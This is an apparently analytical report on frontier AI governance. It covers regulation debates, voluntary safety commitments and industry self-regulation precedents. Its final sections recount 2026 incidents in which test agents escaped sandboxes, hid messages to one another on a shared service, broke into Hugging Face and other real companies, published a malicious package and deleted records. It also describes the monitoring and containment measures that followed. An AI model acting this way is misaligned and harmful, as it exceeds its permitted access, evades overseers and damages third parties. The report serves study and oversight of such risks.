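
### Whether officials know enough

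A regulator has to decide what is dangerous, but developers know far more about their models than it does. They see the training data, the failed experiments and the unreleased models. CAISI has a small budget and can't hire many people away from companies that pay much more. Even specialists disagree about measurement. On ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, which would make it hard to write a law that limits how fast it advances.

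Rules can also outlast the technology they describe. An analysis in Lawfare criticises state and federal proposals that treat AI as static and uniform, because their definitions may not fit later models. For example, in early 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic used about 67% of their combined computing power for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and 5% for the later training that refines its skills. Qian cites a projection that by late 2026 the shares would be 7% and 55%. On those figures, a 2024 law that counted only pre-training would miss most of the computing power used.

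Amodei's change of mind also supports this argument. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks of stronger ones. Three years later, he considers a slowdown urgent. If he is right about both, a 2023 statute to slow development would have come too early, and Congress might have found it hard to correct.

But if developers know more than officials, a rule can require them to share what they know, for example by reporting test results or giving evaluators access. Amodei cites the precedent of bank supervisors who work inside the banks they oversee. Such a rule also stays useful longer than a technical threshold, because a duty to report that an agent has entered someone else's computer makes sense whatever kind of model did it.

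A company can write a disclosure report that satisfies the law without revealing much. In the newsletter review *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling developer would find hard to game. Independent audits would help, but the auditor would still need to understand the model.

Opponents of regulation also have to explain who would judge developers instead of regulators. Sacks relies on product liability, under which judges and juries decide after an accident whether a product was defective or its maker careless. Judges and juries usually know less about AI than CAISI's testers and have to learn about it from experts paid by each side. Government's lack of expertise is therefore a reason not to write detailed instructions for building models, but a much weaker reason not to require developers to test, disclose and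 report.

### Whether rules protect large companies

Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the companies instead of the public. Established companies can benefit even from rules that cost them money if those rules cost their challengers more.

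Compliance often has a fixed cost, which burdens small developers more. If an audit costs $5 million, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01% of it, while a start-up with $20 million spends 25%. Large developers can also lend officials their experts and help write the tests. Sacks adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, isn't independent because it has ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He predicted "pure regulatory capture" under a proposed AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers.

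Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to go public. Its critics also point to open models, which let small companies build on others' work. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic did not sign a July letter defending open models, although it said it had never advocated a ban.

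Still, parts of Amodei's proposal are hard to explain as regulatory capture. A company trying to protect itself would normally want a single federal rule that replaced stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits once it complied. In November, Amodei asked for a federal minimum that states could exceed, and said compliance should not shield developers, including his own company, from liability.

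Sacks's description of the market also weakens his argument. He says that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and that their competitors "aren't even at the frontier". If so, a law that applied only to frontier models would burden only the two companies he accuses of wanting it. A challenger would face the cost when it reached the law's threshold, by which time it would have spent heavily on computing power and could probably afford an audit.

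The voluntary system has favoured large companies too, because many smaller developers never learned the terms of the August review framework. Publishing the framework would have helped them more than having no statute did. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

The danger of regulatory capture is real, and it counts most against licences with high fixed costs and standards that the leading companies write themselves. Congress can reduce the danger by exempting small developers, publishing the criteria and paying for independent testers, but it can't remove it, because any regulator of frontier AI will need advice from people who have built these systems.

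### Whether officials would abuse the power

On a podcast released on 7 November, Sacks predicted that Democrats would create a federal department of AI and require developers to get its approval for frontier models. Its staff would demand changes over "disinformation", he said, just as officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts during the COVID-19 pandemic. Because so many people now get information from AI, whoever approves a model could influence what they read.

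Some current proposals would grant broad powers. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan campaigned for an agency that could inspect developers, block releases and order a shutdown. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House, the Homeland Security secretary could order companies to slow, suspend or shut down AI products. Neither proposal is about disinformation, and Sacks was describing a fear rather than a bill. But if a statute doesn't define the danger it is meant to address, officials can use its powers for other purposes.

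The best evidence for his argument comes from the administration he has advised. That administration gave Anthropic no reasons for the June export order, and a federal judge found in August that it had retaliated against the company for its speech. Developers that disagree with officials therefore have good reason to worry.

However, none of those actions needed a new law. Officials used export and procurement statutes, and they limited GPT-5.6 through an informal request. If Congress passes nothing, officials will keep these powers and developers still will not know when officials will use them. This argument is therefore stronger against informal pressure, which gives a developer little to challenge, than against published rules. A developer could use a published rule to compare its treatment with a competitor's and to show a judge where officials had departed from the text.

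A statute could limit discretion further by listing the dangers that justify a delay, such as help with biological weapons, and by ruling out lawful opinions as a reason. It could also require written reasons and a decision within 30 days. According to Freedom Bunker, Senate negotiators, including the Republican majority leader, John Thune, want the government to be able to block models it deems unsafe but would let companies challenge the decision in federal court.

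Published rules would not prevent all abuse, because some tests have to stay secret and judges often defer to officials on national security. The D.C. Circuit did so when it upheld one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. An official who wanted to punish a company could still call its model dangerous, but the official would have to put the claim in writing, and the company could answer with its own test results.

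### Whether developers will police themselves

In his September post, Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI already have strong commercial reasons to be careful, because their customers don't want agents that behave unpredictably and a serious cyberattack by one of their products could bring enormous lawsuits. After the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability.

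Amodei agrees with part of this, describing a "race to the top" in which one company's good practices oblige others to follow. Anthropic asks recruits to tell the employers they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and he says those employers then take more interest in that practice. No agency had ordered OpenAI to pause its own training, but in July Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced it to, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

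The main objection, named in that article's title, is that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but when both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The illustrative numbers below rank the results for one developer from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Its rival slows down | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 3 | 1 |
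| It races | 4 | 2 |

Racing is better than slowing down whether the rival slows down (4 against 3) or races (2 against 1). Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

Many people inside the companies say they are in this position. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing AI development, but did not ask it to slow development now. OpenAI endorsed the aim of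 this effort as a company. By 2 August, the statement had 1,324 signatures, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

Sacks replies that two companies can reach an agreement more easily than twenty. He has a point, because rivals that deal with each other repeatedly can each promise to slow down for as long as the other does. Embedded evaluators would help them detect cheating. But Google, Meta, xAI and Moonshot would gain customers while the two leaders waited. A joint slowdown might also break competition law, and Sacks says nobody needs to suspend that law.

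A different limit of liability is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If a developer worth $200 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $800 billion in damage, the expected harm to others is $8 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $2 billion. It therefore has too little incentive to spend on prevention. Liability works much better as an incentive to prevent small, frequent accidents.

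American victims also have to prove fault in many cases. The European Union is closer to the system Sacks has in mind. Its strict product-liability rules start on 9 December (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Under strict liability, a victim must show that a defective product caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. American lawmakers who want to rely on lawsuits instead of a regulator could adopt a similar rule, though it would be a new restriction on developers.

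Amodei does not think self-regulation by large technology companies is a "complete solution", and wants regulation in addition to liability. Karpf is more sceptical of the companies. He thinks a few unrestrained firms racing for market share and investment will produce the worst results, and that regulation can change their incentives.

If developers had enough reason to prevent serious harm, none of the disputed restrictions would be needed. But this argument is weakest for the most serious dangers, because the harm could exceed what a company can pay and rivals can gain by taking less care. The argument is stronger for leaving ordinary product quality to the market than for leaving the containment of hacking agents to it.

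### What the public wants

Opinion polls from before the 2026 incidents showed more support for regulation than opposition to it. In 2024 the Pew Research Center asked American adults whether they were more concerned that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About 58% chose "not far enough" and 21% chose "too far". In 2025 Gallup asked people whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. About 80% preferred to keep the rules, and 9% preferred speed.

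Those answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans want the fastest possible development, but they don't show support for any particular law. "Rules for AI safety" could mean anything from a reporting duty to a licence. The pollsters didn't mention a Chinese lead in either question or ask people to choose whether Congress or the president should make the rules. A voter who trusts neither Trump nor a future Democratic administration with the power to block a model could still have given the majority answer to both questions.

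## Whether developers keep their voluntary commitments

The public record of developers' voluntary commitments is mixed. By the end of 2024, all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments of 2023 were publishing what their main models could do, but researchers found no adequate public evidence that 11 of them protected those models from theft. Developers can also rewrite a promise before it becomes hard to keep, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

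### What companies promised in 2023

President Biden announced the first commitments on 21 July 2023 with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Three of the eight promises in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) dealt with security:

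- **Testing.** Companies would test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.
- **Model weights.** They would invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against disloyal employees to protect weights they had not released.
- **Vulnerability reporting.** They would make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws in their AI systems.

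The other five commitments covered sharing information about risks, marking AI-generated content, reporting what models can and cannot do, studying harm to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer.

The companies promised to test models before release, which set no deadline for testing models they used only internally. The July version also covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, so a company whose next model was weaker than GPT-4 could sign without having to do anything new for it. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best model.

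The companies said they would follow the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The commitments remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's AI order, but the White House never set up a way to check whether the companies were complying.

### What the companies could show

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 signatories on the eight promises, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company. They disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, partly because the promises were vague, and the whole team settled those cases. A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that the answer was yes. The team ignored leaks and news reports,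 and used nothing published after 31 December 2024.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%. xAI, which signed the Accord in 2026, has no score because it had not signed the 2023 commitments.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Only Anthropic described a programme against insider threats, while OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments and limits on access. The average score is 17% in the paper's abstract but 22.9% in its results section. The higher figure cannot be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7%, because the average could then be at most 21%.

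Companies also scored poorly on vulnerability reporting, averaging 34%, and eight scored zero. This is harder to excuse than silence about security, because a reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of danger named in the commitments.

Some of the high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated content, but many earned those points automatically because their models did not produce audio or images. Meta received credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

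A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done, and a developer may have good reason to keep its security measures secret. But at least one company had publicly met each of the three tests on weight security, so the others could probably have disclosed more than they did.

The study also cannot show whether signing changed what companies did, because Wang and colleagues did not score companies that had refused to sign or compare the signatories' conduct before and after. Early signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%, which may only mean that the companies already doing most of this work signed first. To make future promises easier to judge, the researchers recommend that companies report publicly within about six months on how they carried out each one.

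### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies signed a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The promises are set out in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and more organisations had joined by February 2025. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks and which ones it would consider intolerable. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds.

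Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, and by early 2026 eleven other companies had similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. The frameworks therefore show that these companies kept the promise to publish, but are little evidence of whether they would keep the promise to stop.

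Developers did less well on an earlier promise to give outsiders access. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet provided access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cites. Less than six months had passed since the summit, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the American institute later in 2024, but the delay shows that companies can be slow to keep a promise that has no deadline.

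The frameworks have had some influence on legislation. Anthropic (2026) points out that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on its duties under the Californian and European rules, and said its main framework includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI can drop those extra practices, but not its legal duties, by rewriting the framework.

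### Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stricter protection against misuse and theft. In the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly promised to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe only if its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Many readers understood this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

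The company had already changed smaller parts of the policy. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed testing. In May 2025, the month it began applying its third safety level to its models, it dropped the requirement that security at that level stop sophisticated insiders. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that excluding them hardly changed the risk.

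On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the language about pausing. It gave three main reasons:

- **Its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous.** Models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But passing did not prove that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that better models were available before they ended.
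- **The government was not acting.** Anthropic had hoped that dangerous results would persuade officials to regulate the whole industry, but politicians had turned to competitiveness and growth.
- **The company could not meet the strictest standards alone.** It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers from stealing weights was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

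Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that a developer that paused alone would let careless competitors set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two cases. It will delay if it has a significant lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its main competitors can make such an argument, it will also wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. The hardest case, in which a reckless competitor is close behind, meets neither condition, so the new policy lets Anthropic continue. In April, however, the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate.

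Anthropic has replaced the old pledge with a list of safety goals and a risk report published every three to six months. It also hires an outsider about once a year to check whether it followed its own procedures, but not whether its safeguards worked. An outside expert must review a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

Critics think this gives up too much. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi writes that the company is replacing hard barriers to release with arguments that only it has to find reasonable, and that it changed earlier requirements when they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks and that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also note that the new policy removed references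 to cyber operations, which had never been a formal category, without explaining why. Within months, officials were restricting Anthropic's models because of their hacking abilities.

Yet Williams and Freund came to view the change more favourably after studying it. The old pledge was already conditional, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent safeguards. They also point out that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not have kept.

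This argument is a fair defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it is a poor reason to rely on promises to pause. The company published the change on the day it took effect and explained it at length, so it did not secretly break its word. But it withdrew the pledge before the pledge ever required it to stop, so nobody can know whether it would have done so. Anthropic now writes that the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably to have third parties govern all relevant developers.

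### Promises that depend on competitors

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the "Critical" level must also have safeguards during development. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

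OpenAI attached four conditions to that clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its commitments quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared, and the essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the document "isn't much of a commitment".

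Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in its February 2025 framework, writing that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

All three companies can therefore relax their safeguards because of what a competitor does. If Google weakened a safeguard because OpenAI had released a risky model, Anthropic could cite Google's decision as a reason to do the same, and none of them would have broken its framework. The clauses can also lead to stronger safeguards, since Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

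OpenAI has since asked for common rules. On 28 September 2026, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI also proposed shared thresholds in a later post, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

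### When keeping a promise pays

A developer that cares only about money will keep a costly promise if it gains less by breaking the promise than it expects to lose. It loses money only if someone finds out, so the condition is:

gain from breaking the promise < chance of detection × (penalty + loss of reputation)

Suppose a developer has promised to monitor all its test agents, but could save $100 million a year by secretly monitoring only a few. If the public found out, the developer would lose customers worth $300 million. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

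| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Fine | Loss of reputation | Expected loss from breaking the promise | Does it keep the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise alone | 10% | None | $300 million | $30 million | No |
| Promise with a published audit | 50% | None | $300 million | $150 million | Yes |
| Fine without an audit | 10% | $200 million | $300 million | $50 million | No |
| Fine with a published audit | 50% | $200 million | $300 million | $250 million | Yes |

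The audit helps more than the fine because it makes detection five times as likely. Without an audit, the fine would have to exceed $700 million to change the developer's decision. But the audit has to be public. If the auditor reports only to the company's directors, as under the Accord, customers are hardly more likely to learn of the breach, and the expected loss may stay close to $30 million.

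Competition can change this result. If a rival is about to overtake the developer, the saved computing power might be worth $200 million instead of $100 million. The published audit alone would then not be enough to make the developer keep its commitment, because the expected loss is only $150 million. The audit and the fine together would still be enough.

The table also leaves out the option of withdrawing the promise. Suppose the developer could announce a weaker policy, give its reasons and lose only $50 million worth of customers. With a published audit, keeping the promise costs $100 million and secretly breaking it costs an expected $150 million, so the developer would rewrite it. Audits can therefore make a company more honest about a voluntary promise without making the company keep it. A company can't rewrite a statute this way, though it can lobby to change one.

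Real safeguards can also require substantial computing power. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. No federal rule required OpenAI to accept this overhead. It did so after an incident had damaged its reputation and brought the threat of regulation, which is when, based on the example, we would expect a company to spend most on safety.

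The formula leaves out other reasons for keeping a promise. Employees may resign if their company breaks one, and some executives believe in the safeguards. Anthropic says its original policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The example is therefore most useful for promises whose violation outsiders can't easily detect, such as those on internal monitoring and weight security.

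### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry has already tried making promises without penalties. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt.

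The programme had six codes with more than 100 management practices. Companies were told to reduce pollution, for example, but each could decide by how much. They assessed their own progress every year and sent the results to the association, which did not require outside verification. By the time of the main study, the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used ten years of the toxic emissions reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had required since 1987, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared every plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

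The companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their part of the industry. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members. Some tests suggested that they improved more slowly, but this evidence is weak, because the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for lasting differences between companies. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would make them look worse.

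The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. This may be because Responsible Care drew public attention to the companies outside it, which then improved faster. Lenox later attributed the progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to The Duke Chronicle (2002).

King and Lenox think that membership could hide a company's carelessness, since the public could not easily tell careful members from careless ones, and a careless member could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that one company's failure often harms the whole industry, so each company has an incentive to leave the effort to others.

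By 2002 the association had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the study with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. He concludes that successful programmes usually combine outside checks with pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation.

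### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO and Responsible Care were both industries' own responses to disasters, but only INPO had a federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could order a reactor to shut down.

King and Lenox report that INPO twice shared its assessment of an operator with the commission, which could then inspect the operator itself. In one of the two cases, the commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees, who judged INPO highly successful in reducing accident risk and called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An operator that ignored INPO's advice had to expect that the commission might hear about it.

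The comparison does not prove that the regulator caused the difference. INPO had fewer members, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator that spent more on safety was less likely to lose customers. The commission also regulated reactors directly, which makes it hard to separate its effect from INPO's.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Frontier AI in December 2026 |
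|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies in the association | A much smaller group of operators | Six signatories of the Accord |
| Competition between them | Strong | Limited by regulation | Very strong |
| Outside check | None required | Federal regulator | Auditors the companies choose |
| Who could order a company to stop? | Nobody under the programme | The regulator | No federal agency with a clear power over domestic training |
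| Public data on results | Compulsory emissions reports | The regulator's own inspections | No general federal duty to report incidents |

Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few leading developers, which helps because each can watch the others and all would suffer if one caused a disaster. They also share some safety methods through the Frontier Model Forum, much as INPO's members learned from each other. The Forum's six members had the six highest scores in Wang and colleagues' study, so the AI companies with the weakest records do not seem to have been eager to join, unlike the dirtier chemical companies.

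In most other respects, AI developers are more like the chemical companies. They compete fiercely and set many of their own targets. A developer that found a competitor's safeguards dangerously weak could tell CAISI, but CAISI could not order the competitor to improve them. An American equivalent of INPO for AI would also not cover Chinese developers.

AI is also harder to measure than either industry. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law required both to report the same emissions in the same way. Researchers have no such record of how often AI agents escape from tests or how well developers guard their weights. Inspectors also know far more about how a reactor can fail than evaluators know about how next year's model might fail. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to demand information before it could do for developers what the Nuclear Regulatory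 Commission did for INPO.

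## What developers did in the 2026 security incidents

OpenAI notified Hugging Face the same day it worked out that its agents had broken into the company. Anthropic took three days after finding the evidence to notify organisations its models had hacked. No government order required either developer to do so. But OpenAI had missed warning signs for weeks, and Anthropic discovered some break-ins only months after they happened. In both cases, most of the delay came before the developer knew what its models had done, so a promise to report incidents quickly would have shortened it very little.

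### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no direct internet access, and switched off safeguards that it uses in its products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model used only internally. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards also took part.

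The agents could download software through a shared internal service. They used it to leave each other messages, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then got into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July, using login details that other people had accidentally exposed online. According to OpenAI, they downloaded four private code repositories and took less than 13 hours to go from initial access to administrator-level access in several parts of the network.

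The company's technical report describes several earlier chances to intervene:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to a cyber test and saw that agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that they did not need to stop the test.
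- **5 July.** After the service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, cancelled the agents' credentials and rebuilt it, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

Agents reached the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that the company had informed law enforcement and did not know which model had powered the attack. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

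On 19 July OpenAI staff investigated further after an alert about a separate attack, in which agents had targeted the company's own systems. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the break-in, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

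### Anthropic's models and four incidents

Anthropic searched its own records in response to OpenAI's announcement. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the review began on 23 July, covered 141,006 test runs and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

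- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of its fictional target. It took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in September that the model had also deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
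- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the system was real.

The search missed a fourth incident in January, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while collecting records for the research group METR. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million records and reported no other case as serious when it disclosed the incident on 9 September.

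### Other incidents in 2026

On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported a similar problem, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that, in this case, the model was supposed to have internet access.

Jungco (2026), in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*, reports that Anthropic was investigating a claim that outsiders had reached Claude Mythos Preview through a supplier's systems in April, days after its limited release. Safeguards against escaping agents would not have prevented this kind of unauthorized access.

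A Gemini model was involved in an incident that affected three companies in May. The incident was confirmed only about 19 September, after a press report, which was 111 to 141 days later depending on the day in May. The Australian government learned on 10 September of an incident involving its Medicare portal that had happened 84 days earlier, on 18 June. Meta had an incident in August, and OpenAI had another during a training run on 20 September.

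### How long each step took

OpenAI and Anthropic published enough dates to distinguish how long they took to discover each incident from how long they took to report it. Where Anthropic gave only the month, not the exact date, the table shows a range.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents | Anthropic's fourth incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of event | 11–13 July | April for the earliest | January |
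| Developer knew | 20 July | 24 July | August |
| Victim told | 20 July | 27 July, for the two organisations it could reach | Unknown, but by 9 September |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | 30 July | 9 September |
| Who discovered it | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its agents | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Days from event to developer's knowledge | 9 | 85–114 | 182–242 |
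| Days from event to telling the victim | 9 | 88–117 | Unknown |
| Days from event to developer's disclosure | 10 | 91–120 | 221–251 |

The figures for the three incidents are measured from the earliest one. Anthropic's victims could have learned of the incidents three days sooner with faster notification, and the first victim could have learned about three months sooner with faster detection.

The dates come from the developers. Hugging Face's statement supports OpenAI's account of the days around 16 July, but Anthropic did not name the organisations whose systems its models had entered, so outsiders cannot ask them when Anthropic first contacted them.

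### Failures of containment

OpenAI's agents exploited previously unknown flaws to get past a barrier. Anthropic's models had no barrier to get past because the company and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about whether the test machines were connected to the internet. Neither noticed the mistake until July.

A promise like the Accord's to have outsiders check whether controls work as intended would probably have helped Anthropic more than OpenAI. An auditor who compared Anthropic's test environment with its description could have found the open connection in an afternoon. OpenAI's sandbox might have passed the same check, because a list of settings doesn't show an unknown flaw. The agents could also leave messages using only the permissions they needed to install software. To find such weaknesses, OpenAI would have needed someone to attack the sandbox before the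 test.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to three practices. Before a test, testers should have the model try to escape from the sandbox under close supervision and without internet access. They should also check that the exercise can be solved and tell the model which systems are off limits. Anthropic says it follows these practices itself.

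In April, before the incidents, it had started a company-wide programme to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But it concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Even a large safety effort can therefore leave gaps in areas the developer does not consider dangerous.

OpenAI has been removing or restricting internet connections throughout its research systems and adding independent layers of protection, so that agents would have to defeat several at once. These measures might have stopped the July attack if they had been in place, though OpenAI's agents had already shown they could find new flaws within days.

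### Failures of detection

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts, but the larger failure was in how people responded. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. Staff decided on 27 June to let the test continue, two weeks before the agents first broke into Hugging Face. On 5 July they took the problem much more seriously, but treated it mainly as a fault in one service. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand at the time that the agents were working together.

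OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of models' chains of thought (the reasoning they write out before they act) to more of its training and testing. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

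That may be true, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for. A warning is also useful only if someone acts on it, so the 30-minute rule may matter more than the new monitors. The responders on 27 June had a real alert and had already traced it to the agents, so such a rule would have required them to stop the test.

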